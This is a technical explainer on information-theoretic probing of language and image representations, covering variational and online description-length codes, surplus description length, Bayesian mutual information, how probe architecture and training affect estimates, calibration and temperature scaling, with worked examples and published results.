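Description length reflects how many labelled examples a probe needs to reach its best loss, which V-information doesn't. It is the number of bits needed to send all the labels to someone who has only the representations, including the bits needed to convey the probe that predicts them. Yogatama and colleagues used a code of this kind to evaluate language representations in 2019, and Voita and Titov turned it into a general probing method in 2020.

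### The transmission problem

Alice again has N representations with their labels, and Bob has only the representations. She wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If both already have the same predictor q, the cost is

$$L_{\text{data}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2 q(y_i|x_i)$$

When a probe's predicted probabilities are used to encode N labels, the message length is N times the probe's cross-entropy on those labels, so training the probe to lower its loss also shortens the message. Without a predictor, a uniform code uses log₂ K bits for each label, where K is the number of possible labels, for a total of N log₂ K bits. On average, the probe's saving per label over a code based only on label frequencies can't exceed the mutual information between the representations and the labels.

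But Bob doesn't have Alice's trained probe. If the code length left out the probe, Alice could train a large network until it had memorised every label. The labels would then take almost no bits to send, because all the information would be in the weights. Voita and Titov therefore also count the bits needed to convey the probe, either directly through its weights or indirectly through the examples needed to train it.

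### The variational code

The simplest way to include the weights in the description length is to send them before the labels. Alice and Bob agree on a prior distribution over weights, α, and a precision δ to which Alice rounds each weight. Sending m weights θ then takes −log₂(α(θ)δ^m) bits. This is very inefficient for a neural probe. The probe in Voita and Titov's main experiment has 1,024 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 units and 45 outputs, or about 2.07 million weights. Even at one bit each, these would take 2,070 kilobits, while the best complete code for the part-of-speech labels took only 82 kilobits.

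The variational code costs less because it doesn't specify each weight exactly. Alice fits a distribution over the weights, β, and the expected cost is

$$L_{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\alpha) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2 q_\theta(y_i|x_i)\right]$$

The expectation is the average number of bits needed to encode the labels when the weights are drawn from β. The KL term is the number of bits needed to encode the weights. If a weight can take almost any value without harming the predictions, β can leave it at its prior distribution, and it adds no bits. Suppose the prior for one weight is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Encoding the weight takes 3.3 bits if β gives it a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, and 6.6 bits if the standard deviation is 0.01.

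Training minimises the whole expression, so a weight becomes precise only if the precision saves more bits in encoding the labels than it adds to the description of the weight. Voita and Titov used a prior that also removes unneeded neurons, so the probe shrinks during training.

### The online code

The online code, also known as the prequential code, never sends the weights. Alice and Bob agree on an architecture, a random seed, a training procedure and a series of block boundaries t₁ < t₂ < … < t_S = N. Alice sends the first t₁ labels with the uniform code. Both then train a probe on these labels, and since they follow the same procedure on the same data, they get the same weights. Alice uses this probe to encode the next block. Both then train a new probe on all the labels sent so far, and they continue until Bob has the whole dataset:

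$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{j=1}^{S-1}\ \sum_{i=t_j+1}^{t_{j+1}}\log_2 q_j(y_i|x_i)$$

Here q_j is the probe trained on the first t_j examples. Each probe is scored on labels outside its training data, so memorising old labels helps only if it improves predictions of new ones.

In this invented example, 800 words each have one of four possible labels, so the uniform code takes 2 bits per label, or 1,600 bits in total. The block boundaries are at 100, 200, 400 and 800 words.

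| Words in block | Bits per label, representation A | Block cost, A | Bits per label, representation B | Block cost, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 2.0 | 200 | 2.0 | 200 |
| 101–200 | 0.8 | 80 | 1.6 | 160 |
| 201–400 | 0.5 | 100 | 1.0 | 200 |
| 401–800 | 0.4 | 160 | 0.4 | 160 |
| Total | | 540 | | 720 |

Once the probes have 400 training examples, they do equally well on A and B. The 180-bit difference comes from the two middle blocks, where the probes on B have too few examples to predict well.

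Voita and Titov also split the online code into a data part and a model part. The data part is the cross-entropy of a probe trained on the whole dataset, and the model part is the remainder. If that final probe's cross-entropy is also 0.4 bits per label, the data part is 320 bits, which leaves a model part of 220 bits for A and 400 bits for B. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) similarly interprets the extra loss before the predictor converges as the number of bits used to describe the predictor.

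Both codes exclude the bits needed to specify the probe's architecture and training procedure, so a description length is always relative to a particular probe design.

### Part-of-speech codes for ELMo

Voita and Titov tried both codes on ELMo, using the 45 tags of the Penn Treebank and its 950,028 training words. The first block of their online code covered 0.1% of the data, and each later boundary came at roughly double the one before, which made eleven blocks in all. They also encoded the labels of Hewitt and Liang's control task, which gives each distinct word a fixed random tag. Layer 0 consists of ELMo's word vectors. Accuracies are in per cent and code lengths in kilobits:

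| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, control | Variational code, real | Variational code, control | Online code, real | Online code, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, yet the random tags take 302 kilobits to encode and the real ones take 173. At layer 2, the random tags take 717 kilobits and the real ones 115. The compression ratios imply that a uniform code would take about 5,100 kilobits, so even the random tags compress well. This is because the probe can predict a word's tag once it has learned it.

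The variational probes were also smaller for the real tags than for the control tags. At layer 0, training reduced the two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 33 and 49 for the real tags, and to 214 and 137 for the control tags. At layer 2, the figures were 75 and 41 for the real tags, and 308 and 481 for the control tags.

Part of the gap between the two tasks comes from the design of the control task. Nothing predicts a word's random tag before the word first appears, so any code must use the tag's full entropy for each distinct word. In a hypothetical dataset with 10,000 distinct words and a tag entropy of 4 bits, this alone would take 40 kilobits. Real tags don't have this fixed requirement, since a probe can guess a new word's tag from similar words. The comparison therefore shows that the real tags follow a regularity that ELMo's vectors make easy to learn, but not that the probe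 for those tags avoids memorising words.

#### Ten probe settings

Voita and Titov repeated the experiment with one and two hidden layers of 50, 100, 250, 500 and 1,000 units. These are the ranges over all ten settings:

| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, control | Online code, real | Online code, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.5–93.7 | 92.7–97.2 | 163–173 | 275–438 |
| 1 | 97.5–97.8 | 82.0–92.7 | 87–96 | 477–790 |
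| 2 | 97.0–97.3 | 75.0–89.4 | 107–116 | 696–1,016 |

At layer 0, accuracy was higher on the control labels than on the real labels in eight of the ten settings. Voita and Titov count these eight results as errors of the accuracy measure. The code for the real labels was shorter than the code for the control labels in all ten settings.

The conclusion that code length is stable and accuracy isn't needs some qualification. Accuracy on the real tags hardly changed across settings, and it always ranked the layers in the same order as the online code. Control accuracy varied, but so did the control code lengths, by as much as 66% at layer 1. The control codes were so long that they remained much longer than the real ones in every setting. Code length has a clearer advantage when only the random seed changes. In that case, accuracy sometimes reversed the order of layers 1 and 2, while the two layers'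 code lengths for the real tags stayed well apart.

#### Trained and random layers

Voita and Titov also compared trained ELMo with the version that keeps the trained word vectors below random layers. These online codes, in kilobits, come from a different collection of text. The last two columns give the random layer's improvement over the word vectors as a share of the trained layer's improvement, calculated from the code lengths and from the accuracies:

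| Task | Word vectors only | Random layer | Trained layer | Random share, code length | Random share, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 462 | 294 | 192 | 62% | 68% |
| Named entities | 40 | 35 | 27 | 38% | 44% |
| Grammatical dependencies | 175 | 106 | 74 | 68% | 72% |
| Type of phrase | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 | 12% | 16% |

The code for parts of speech is about 50% longer with the random layer than with the trained one, a much more visible difference than 95.7% against 97.8% accuracy. For these tasks, description length spreads the scores out more than accuracy does. But the last two columns are close in every row, so the untrained network accounts for a similar share of the improvement under both measures.

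The variational and online codes mostly agree, which Voita and Titov found surprising because Blier and Ollivier had reported in 2018 that variational codes compress image labels poorly. One exception is coreference, the task of deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing. At layer 2, the variational code is shorter for the random network (54.3 kilobits) than for the trained one (56.8), while the online code is longer for the random network (65 kilobits) than for the trained one (55).

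### The dependence on dataset size

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, object that a description length depends on the number of labels sent. They plot a probe's expected loss on new examples against the number of training examples. Validation loss is the curve's height at one dataset size, and description length is the area under the curve up to that size. Mutual information corresponds to the height the curve approaches with unlimited data, if the probe is flexible enough.

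In the invented example, both probes settle at 0.4 bits per label. If the dataset grew from 800 to 8,000 words at that rate, each code would grow by 2,880 bits, to totals of 3,420 and 3,600. The gap between the codes would shrink from 33% to 5% of the shorter code's length, although the representations would be the same.

A larger dataset can also reverse the ranking of two representations. Whitney and colleagues show this with inputs made of random bits, where the label is 1 if the number of 1s in certain fixed positions is odd. One representation is the raw input, and the other is the label itself, randomly flipped some of the time. Suppose the input has 100 bits and 10% of the labels are flipped. The noisy label is useful immediately, but encoding the true label from it always takes about 0.469 bits per example. With the raw input, an ideal learner needs 1 bit for each label that earlier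 examples don't determine. After 100 such examples, it can solve for the relevant positions and needs no more bits for later labels. The noisy label therefore gives the shorter code up to about 213 examples, and the raw input does after that.

#### Surplus description length

Whitney and colleagues propose choosing a tolerance ε, the loss at which the task counts as solved, and measuring what it costs to reach it. Let L_i be the expected loss on new examples of a probe trained on i examples. The surplus description length (SDL) adds up the loss above the tolerance:

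$$\mathrm{SDL}(\varepsilon) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\max(0,\ L_i-\varepsilon)$$

They also define the ε sample complexity, the smallest number of training examples for which the loss is at most ε. In the invented example with ε = 0.5 bits, representation A has an SDL of 150 + 30 = 180 bits and a sample complexity of 200. Representation B has an SDL of 150 + 110 + 100 = 360 bits and a sample complexity of 400. Extending the dataset to 8,000 words changes none of these figures, because the probes' loss is already below ε.

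#### Reversals on real data

The reversal also happens on real data. Whitney and colleagues compared three representations of handwritten digits: the raw pixels, the last hidden layer of a network trained on photographs, and eight numbers from a variational autoencoder, a network trained to compress and regenerate the digits. The autoencoder's representation gave the shortest code for the labels with 60 labelled digits, but with 31,936, the code from the photograph network's representation was less than half as long as either of the others.

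They then repeated Voita and Titov's part-of-speech task on ELMo. With 461 labelled words, the word vectors had the shortest code, 12% shorter than layer 1's. With 474,838 words, layer 1's code was 43% shorter than that of the word vectors. At the smaller size, SDL and sample complexity gave only lower bounds, because no probe had reached the tolerance of 0.1. At the larger size, the word vectors still hadn't reached it, while layer 1 had reached it by 237,967 words and layer 2 by 474,838. Layer 2's SDL was 2.6 times layer 1's, but its ordinary code was only 24% longer.

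The layers rank in the same order on the larger dataset as in Voita and Titov's experiment, so the objection doesn't overturn their ranking. However, the objection does mean that a ranking based on a few hundred labels may not hold for a larger dataset.

SDL still depends on the choice of tolerance. In the example with random bits, a tolerance of 0.5 bits favours the flipped label, which meets it almost immediately, while a tolerance of 0.4 bits rules that label out. Whitney and colleagues reply that the tolerance, unlike dataset size, makes explicit what counts as success. For research benchmarks, they suggest setting the tolerance to the validation loss of a large model trained on the raw data. They also acknowledge that their measures depend on the probe's architecture and training.

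### Bayesian mutual information

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, keep the dataset size as part of the question. They ask how much information a learner can extract from a representation after receiving a particular set of N labelled examples, d_N. The learner starts with a prior over the weights θ and updates it on the examples. It then predicts by averaging over the updated distribution:

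$$q(y|x,d_N) = \int q_\theta(y|x)\,q(\theta|d_N)\,d\theta$$

A second prediction, q(y|d_N), ignores the representation. Bayesian mutual information is the difference between their cross-entropies under the true distribution:

$$I_\theta(X\to Y\,|\,d_N) = \mathbb{E}_p\left[-\log_2 q(y|d_N)\right] - \mathbb{E}_p\left[-\log_2 q(y|x,d_N)\right]$$

If both predictions start out the same, the value is zero before the learner sees any examples. It can become negative when the learner overfits and the representation makes its predictions worse. As the amount of data grows, and under some technical conditions, the value converges to the mutual information if the learner's family of predictors contains the true distribution, and to the family's V-information otherwise.

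#### Why processing can help

Bayesian mutual information doesn't obey the data-processing inequality. Pimentel and Cotterell prove this with a representation that is a random count x with mean μ. The label is 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(x−μ))), so it depends on how far the count is above or below average. Subtracting μ from x is reversible, so it leaves the ordinary mutual information unchanged, but the learner no longer has to estimate μ from its examples.

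Suppose that μ is 5 and x is 7. The true probability of label 1 is then 0.881, and encoding the label with this probability takes 0.527 bits on average. If a learner's examples leave μ equally likely to be 5 or 9, it averages 0.881 and 0.119 and predicts 0.5, so encoding the label takes 1 bit. If the same learner is given x − μ = 2, encoding takes 0.527 bits on average, because the learner no longer has to infer μ from labelled examples. Pimentel and Cotterell argue that pretrained networks such as BERT help in this way, by making information already in the sentence easier to extract.

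#### What the learning curves showed

They measured this quantity for part-of-speech tags and dependency labels in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish. For each task and language, they used 50 dataset sizes, from a single example to the whole corpus. At each size they randomly chose the depth, width and dropout rate of a probe and trained it on every representation.

In English, ALBERT made information easier to extract than BERT or RoBERTa. In the other three languages, multilingual BERT was roughly as informative as fastText, which has no information about context. Fixed random vectors, one for each distinct word, started far behind fastText and slowly approached it as the data grew, most clearly in English. The theory predicts this, since both kinds of vector identify the word and so carry the same mutual information with the label.

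With very little data, the contextual representations had negative Bayesian mutual information with the dependency labels, while fastText's was positive. Pimentel and Cotterell attribute the negative values to overfitting caused by the contextual vectors' many dimensions and a weak prior. The part-of-speech curves seemed close to levelling off in English, Basque and Turkish, but the dependency curves were still changing.

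The Bayesian definition averages over the probe's weights, but this average has no closed form, so Pimentel and Cotterell replaced it with the single most probable set of weights, found by ordinary training with a penalty on large weights. Their experiments therefore computed the usual lower bound on mutual information at many dataset sizes. Averaging over many plausible probes might have given less confident predictions, so some of the negative values may come from the approximation.

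#### A disagreement about surplus description length

Pimentel and Cotterell prefer their measure partly because it converges to a finite value as the dataset grows, while a description length keeps growing whenever H(Y|X) is above zero. They argue that SDL also grows without limit for a Bayesian learner with continuous weights, although Whitney and colleagues describe it as bounded.

The two claims hold for different baselines. Pimentel and Cotterell subtract the true entropy. If a probe's loss after i training examples exceeds that entropy by an amount proportional to 1/i, the total excess grows without limit, roughly as the logarithm of the dataset size. Whitney and colleagues' practical version subtracts a tolerance, so the sum stops growing once the probe's loss stays below it.

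### Codes for language models in 2025 and 2026

Some recent work applies the same codes to fine-tuning, where the network's own weights change. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, want to distinguish fine-tuning that brings out an ability the model already had from fine-tuning that teaches a new one. They take the online code of the training labels and subtract what the same number of new labels would cost under the final model:

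$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[-\log_2 q_{i-1}(y_i|x_i)\right] - n\,L_{\text{test}}$$

Here q_{i−1} is the model before it trains on example i, and L_test is the final model's average loss on new examples. This excess description length (EDL) is easier to compute than an SDL measured from the best achievable loss, because that loss is usually unknown. For random labels, EDL is near zero because training doesn't help the model predict the labels of new examples, while the ordinary code remains long. Donoway and colleagues support the measure with proofs and toy models.

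*The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests an online code on labels whose true description length is known. The training data assign one of 16 labels to each of 128 combinations of a family and an item. A hidden rule generates the labels from a known number of independent random choices, each worth 4 bits. The code, which could fall back on the original model when that gave a shorter code, correctly ordered sources of 4, 64, 128, 256 and 512 bits, but its estimates were between 1.1 and 3.5 times the true length. Rankings from such codes are therefore more reliable than the absolute number of bits.

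Studies that probe fixed representations often report a compression ratio instead of a codelength, and the definition varies. Voita and Titov divide the uniform codelength by the measured codelength, so a higher number means stronger structure. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) does the same for the phonological features of speech sounds. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) inverts the ratio, so a lower number means stronger structure. Voita and Titov's 29.5 for layer 0 would be 0.034 on that scale.

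### How many classifiers each measure needs

All of these measures obtain q from trained classifiers, but the number varies widely. These are the counts for one representation and one task:

| Measure | Trained probes |
|---|---|
| Lower bound on mutual information | 1 at minimum; 50 in the search by Pimentel and colleagues |
| V-information | 1, if label frequencies supply the prediction without the representation |
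| Selectivity | 2, one for the real labels and one for the control |
| Variational code | 1, which Voita and Titov trained for 200 passes through the data |
| Online code | 10 with Voita and Titov's blocks, plus 1 to separate the model cost |
| SDL and sample complexity | 160 for Whitney and colleagues' digits; 80 for their part-of-speech task |
| Bayesian mutual information | 50 per language for Pimentel and Cotterell |

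Estimating SDL required many probes because Whitney and colleagues trained several at each dataset size and averaged the results. For the digits, they used 20 sizes with 8 random seeds each. For parts of speech, they used 10 sizes with 4 seeds each, then 10 more sizes to locate the sample complexity. The probes are small, however, and the part-of-speech evaluation took about an hour on one GPU.

*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) reduces the work by keeping a single probe and updating it on each new batch, mixed with some older examples. Chronos is a time-series model, but the procedure would work equally well with text. The online code needs only a rule that turns the labels already sent into probabilities for the next block, so a softmax over distances to the labelled points can replace the trained probe.

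## How far the estimate depends on the classifier and its training

To get q(y|x) from a probe, a researcher has to choose an architecture, initial weights, an optimiser, a penalty on large weights, an amount of training data and a stopping point. Any of these choices can change q(y|x), and every measure in bits computed from it, even when the representation stays the same.

Published training settings vary widely, even for linear probes. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) trains for 40 passes through the data, with a learning rate of 0.1 and no penalty on large weights. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) uses a different optimiser, Adam, for at most 50 passes, and stops early if the validation loss stays above its minimum for more than three passes. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) also uses Adam, with a learning rate of 0.0003, for 100 passes. It trains five probes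 per network to account for random initial weights and the random order of training examples.

*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) first rescales every dimension of the representation to the same mean and standard deviation, which most earlier work didn't do. As the paper points out, this doesn't affect whether a linear probe can separate the labels. But it changes how strongly a penalty on the weights acts on each dimension, so it can change which separator the probe learns.

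### Twenty-one classifiers trained ten times each

Zhou and Srikumar measured the effect of architecture and initial weights as part of their case for DirectProbe, which groups labelled points instead of training a classifier. The task was to predict the semantic role of a preposition, such as time or place, from its vector. It had 46 possible roles, 4,282 training examples and 457 test examples. The classifiers were logistic regression (a linear probe), four networks with one hidden layer and sixteen with two. Each hidden layer had 32, 64, 128 or 256 units. Zhou and Srikumar set the weight penalty by cross-validation, then trained each classifier ten times from different initial weights on each of five representations. Accuracies are in per cent:

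| Representation | Logistic regression, range | A network with the widest range | Best probe by average | Best single run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 75.93–76.59 | 71.99–76.81 | Two hidden layers, 77.48 | Two hidden layers, 78.77 |
| BERT-large | 72.21–72.43 | 64.33–72.21 | Linear, 72.25 | One or two hidden layers, 73.96 |
| RoBERTa-base | 79.65–80.09 | 76.15–80.09 | Linear, 79.85 | Two hidden layers, 81.18 |
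| RoBERTa-large | 77.46–77.90 | 71.33–75.93 | Linear, 77.70 | One hidden layer, 78.34 |
| ELMo | 76.37–77.02 | 71.33–76.81 | Linear, 76.70 | Linear, 77.02 |

The widest range was on BERT-large, where a probe with hidden layers of 128 and 256 units scored between 64.33% and 72.21%, a difference of 36 test examples. Logistic regression never varied by more than 0.66 points, or three examples. The cross-entropy of a linear probe like this one is a convex function of its weights, and adding the usual penalty on squared weights leaves exactly one minimum, so every run that reaches the minimum produces the same probe. The remaining differences presumably come from runs that stopped slightly short of it. A network with hidden layers can settle in many different minima.

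A linear probe answers part of Zhou and Srikumar's objection to trained classifiers, because its initial weights hardly affect the result. But it can still give the same wrong estimate on every run. On the square whose opposite corners share a label, it would always recover 0 bits of information about the label, although the representation contains 1 bit.

The best architecture depends on the representation and on whether classifiers are compared by their average accuracy or their best single run. Logistic regression had the highest average accuracy on four of the five representations, but the best single run only on ELMo. The highest of ten test scores is partly luck, so comparing best runs favours classifiers whose scores vary a lot. Across all five of Zhou and Srikumar's tasks, the linear probe had the best average in 7 of the 25 combinations of task and representation, networks with one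 hidden layer in 10, and networks with two in 8.

The small test set probably accounts for some of the spread. Suppose ten runs would be equally accurate on unlimited data, but any two of them differ on 60 test examples, with one right and the other wrong. The best and worst of the ten would then be about 3.7 points apart on average. Many of the networks' ranges are no wider than this, but the range of 7.88 points is much wider.

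The ranking of the representations was more stable than the scores. With each of the 21 classifiers, RoBERTa-base had the highest minimum and maximum scores of the five representations, and BERT-large had the lowest. The order in between depended on the classifier. RoBERTa-large scored higher than BERT-base in every run of logistic regression, but with hidden layers of 256 and 64 units, BERT-base ranged from 75.49% to 78.77% and RoBERTa-large from 73.74% to 75.71%. Belinkov mentions earlier studies in which more complex probes scored higher but gave much the same ranking of representations, and calls this evidence somewhat anecdotal.

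### Calibration

Estimates in bits can vary even when accuracy doesn't, because they depend on calibration. A probe is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, 80% of the words to which it gives a 0.8 probability of being a noun should be nouns.

In the two-label example, the likelier label has a true probability of 0.9. Suppose three probes give it 0.8, 0.999 and 0.9999. All three pick the same label every time, so all three are 90% accurate. The first two have cross-entropies of 0.522 and 0.998 bits, as before. For the third, the cross-entropy is

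$$-0.9\log_2 0.9999 - 0.1\log_2 0.0001 = 0.000 + 1.329 = 1.329 \text{ bits}$$

The label has 1 bit of entropy, so the lower bounds on mutual information are 0.478, 0.002 and −0.329 bits. Raising the probability of the predicted label from 0.999 to 0.9999 lowers the loss by about 0.001 bits on each correct prediction and raises it by 3.32 bits on each wrong one. With one prediction in ten wrong, the average loss rises by about 0.33 bits.

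The usual summary of miscalibration, the expected calibration error (ECE), hardly distinguishes these probes. It sorts the test examples into bins S_b by the probability of the top label, then averages the gap between that probability and the accuracy in each bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{|S_b|}{N}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}(S_b) - \mathrm{conf}(S_b)\right|$$

The three probes have ECEs of 0.1, 0.099 and 0.0999. The least confident probe has the largest ECE but by far the best bound. A low ECE therefore does not guarantee an accurate estimate in bits, because a few confident errors can add many bits to the cross-entropy.

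### Splitting the log loss into two parts

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, use a decomposition from Bröcker (2009) that separates miscalibration from a failure to distinguish the labels. Let c(y|x) be the actual frequency of label y among all the representations that receive the same prediction as x. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_p\left[-\log_2 q(y|x)\right] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{KL}(c\,\|\,q)\right]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\left[-\sum_y c(y|x)\log_2 c(y|x)\right]}_{\text{refinement error}}$$

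The calibration error is the cost of giving probabilities that differ from the actual frequencies. The refinement error is the uncertainty about the label that remains for someone who sees only the probe's prediction and knows how often each label follows it. It is low when the predictions separate the labels well. These are the values for the three probes and for one that always gives both labels 0.5, in bits:

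| Probability of the likelier label | Calibration error | Refinement error | Cross-entropy | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.053 | 0.469 | 0.522 | 0.478 |
| 0.999 | 0.529 | 0.469 | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| 0.9999 | 0.860 | 0.469 | 1.329 | −0.329 |
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first three probes have the same refinement error, because each distinguishes the two kinds of representation perfectly. The last probe is perfectly calibrated but useless.

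Refinement error can't be lower than the true conditional entropy H(Y|X). It is higher when a probe gives the same prediction to representations whose true label probabilities differ. This excess is the grouping loss, and with it the average KL divergence that makes the bound loose splits in two:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\right] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,c)\right]}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{KL}(c\,\|\,q)\right]}_{\text{calibration error}}$$

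For the probe that always gives 0.5, the grouping loss is 0.531 bits, which is all the information in the representation.

The two parts, calibration error and grouping loss, need different remedies. Berta and colleagues prove that the calibration error equals the largest possible reduction in loss from relabelling the probe's predictions, for example by replacing every 0.999 with 0.9. A researcher can therefore estimate it by fitting a relabelling function to held-out data and measuring how much the loss falls. Reducing the grouping loss requires a probe that makes finer distinctions between representations.

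### Temperature scaling

The simplest common relabelling method is temperature scaling. It divides every score by a positive number T before the softmax:

$$q_T(y|x) = \frac{e^{s_y/T}}{\sum_k e^{s_k/T}}$$

A temperature T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. Accuracy stays the same because the labels keep their order from most to least probable. One chooses T to minimise cross-entropy on labelled examples that the probe didn't train on. These examples should also be separate from the test set, or the final score would no longer come from a predictor fixed in advance.

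When a two-label probe gives a probability of 0.9999, its two scores differ by ln(0.9999/0.0001) = 9.210. For the correct probability of 0.9, they should differ by ln 9 = 2.197. Dividing the scores by T = 9.210/2.197 = 4.19 raises the bound from −0.329 to 0.531 bits, the full mutual information. For the cautious probe, T = 0.63 raises the bound to the same value.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) brought attention to temperature scaling in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. It was the simplest and fastest of the remedies they compared, and often the most effective. They also observed that miscalibration in modern networks could get worse even as classification error fell.

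A single temperature can't correct every kind of miscalibration. Suppose a probe gives the top label a probability of 0.99 on inputs where the true probability is 0.7, and 0.7 on inputs where it is 0.99. Correcting the probe would require swapping the two probabilities, but temperature scaling always leaves the first prediction more confident than the second.

Temperature scaling turns a linear probe into another linear probe, because dividing all the scores by T is the same as dividing W and b by T. The scaled probe is therefore still in the predictive family, and the result still estimates the information that linear predictors can use. It also means that if training had found the best linear probe for the true distribution, no temperature could improve it. When a temperature other than 1 clearly helps on new data, the weights were too large or too small, whether because of overfitting,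 the weight penalty or the stopping point.

### Weight penalties and stopping points

When a linear probe can separate its training data perfectly, larger weights always reduce the training loss, so only the weight penalty and the stopping point limit the probe's confidence. This is common. A linear classifier fitted the training labels perfectly in 24 of Zhou and Srikumar's 25 combinations of task and representation.

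Berta and colleagues analyse the effect of the penalty for logistic regression. They assume two equally common labels whose representations follow Gaussian distributions with opposite means and the same covariance Σ. The true probability of one label is then 1/(1 + e^(−w*·x)) for some ideal weight vector w*. For a probe with weights w, they define two quantities:

$$\text{confidence} = \sqrt{w^{\top}\Sigma w}, \qquad \text{expertise} = \frac{w^{\top}\Sigma w^*}{\sqrt{w^{\top}\Sigma w}}$$

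Multiplying every weight of a probe by 2 doubles its confidence and leaves its expertise unchanged. The refinement error depends only on expertise, and the calibration error is zero when confidence equals expertise. A probe with a 10% error rate has an expertise of about 2.56. If its confidence is 5.12, dividing its scores by 2 calibrates it exactly.

A weight penalty changes both the direction and the length of the weight vector w, so the penalty that gives the lowest refinement error may not give the lowest calibration error. Choosing the penalty by validation loss compromises between the two. In one example, with half as many dimensions as training examples, choosing the penalty for refinement and then rescaling the weights reduces cross-entropy by 2%, and in other settings the reduction reaches 25%.

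The estimate also depends on when training stops. Berta and colleagues trained an image network and found that its calibration error reached its minimum before its refinement error. The network probably came to separate its training data and grew overconfident while still getting better at telling new examples apart. This would also explain why the fine-tuned models of Ethayarajh and colleagues lost usable information during later passes through the data while their accuracy barely fell.

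Berta and colleagues recommend fitting a temperature after each pass over the training data and stopping where the rescaled validation loss is lowest. This usually reduced test loss for image networks and on larger tabular datasets, but the results were less clear on small or easy datasets. The method is also more prone to overfitting when the validation set is small. They didn't test it on probes of frozen representations, although their analysis of logistic regression covers an idealised linear probe.

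### How well calibrated probes are in recent work

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) measured the calibration of linear probes on 16 frozen image networks, using four datasets of satellite and aerial images. Eight of the networks had been trained on satellite or aerial images, seven on ordinary photographs, and one had random, untrained filters. The researchers chose each probe's weight penalty for accuracy alone.

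On ordinary test images, the probes were fairly well calibrated. The average ECE was 0.034 for the satellite group and 0.038 for the photograph group, with accuracies of 84.7% and 83.9%. The random network had an ECE of 0.039 but an accuracy of only 73.9%, so good calibration doesn't show that a representation is informative.

Small training sets made calibration worse. Lehmann and colleagues ranked the networks with 1% of the training data and again with 75%, and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. τ was 0.75 for accuracy and 0.28 for ECE. If there are no ties, about 88% of pairs of networks kept their order by accuracy and 64% by ECE. The ECE ranking is unstable partly because many of the networks have similar ECE, so small changes can reorder them. These figures don't show how stable a ranking by bits would be, because bits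 depend on both calibration and refinement.

Calibration also failed when the test images differed from the training images. Under simulated cloud of medium severity, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%, and nearly every probe became overconfident. Fitting a temperature to 400 clear images didn't help; in the satellite group, the ECE was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after. A Gaussian-process probe, which averages over many possible functions, roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images. Most probing studies avoid such an extreme change because they draw their training and test words from the same corpus. The problem could still arise if a probe were trained on news text and its cross-entropy measured on social media posts.

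More complex probes can be worse calibrated when labels are scarce. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes on the internal states of five language models to predict whether a model's answer was correct. With 600 training examples per subject area, logistic regression had the lowest calibration error, and networks with one or two hidden layers did substantially worse in every area. The paper suggests that the relevant information is already largely linearly separable and that the larger probes overfit. Overfitting alone is enough to explain the result, since an overfitted probe could be badly calibrated whether or not the information is linearly separable.

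### Why keeping the best run doesn't settle a ranking

Pimentel and colleagues defend trained probes on the grounds that a poor one only loosens the lower bound, so a researcher can keep the best of many. For a single representation, this deals well with the variation between runs. The BERT-large run that scored 64.33% does no harm if a better run is available, and a researcher can adjust the temperature of a badly calibrated probe before the final test.

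The defence fails when the aim is to rank representations, because the best bound on one may be much looser than the best bound on the other. Suppose that both labels are equally common. With representation A, the likelier label has a true probability of 0.95, so the mutual information is 1 − 0.286 = 0.714 bits. With representation B, it has a probability of 0.9, and the mutual information is 0.531 bits. The best probe found for B is perfectly calibrated, while the best one for A gives the likelier label 0.999. The bound for A is then

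$$1 - \left(-0.95\log_2 0.999 - 0.05\log_2 0.001\right) = 1 - 0.500 = 0.500 \text{ bits}$$

Both bounds are valid, but they rank B above A even though A carries more information and its probe is more accurate (95% versus 90%). Training more probes on A might not help, because every run could be overconfident for the same reason, such as a weight penalty that is too small.

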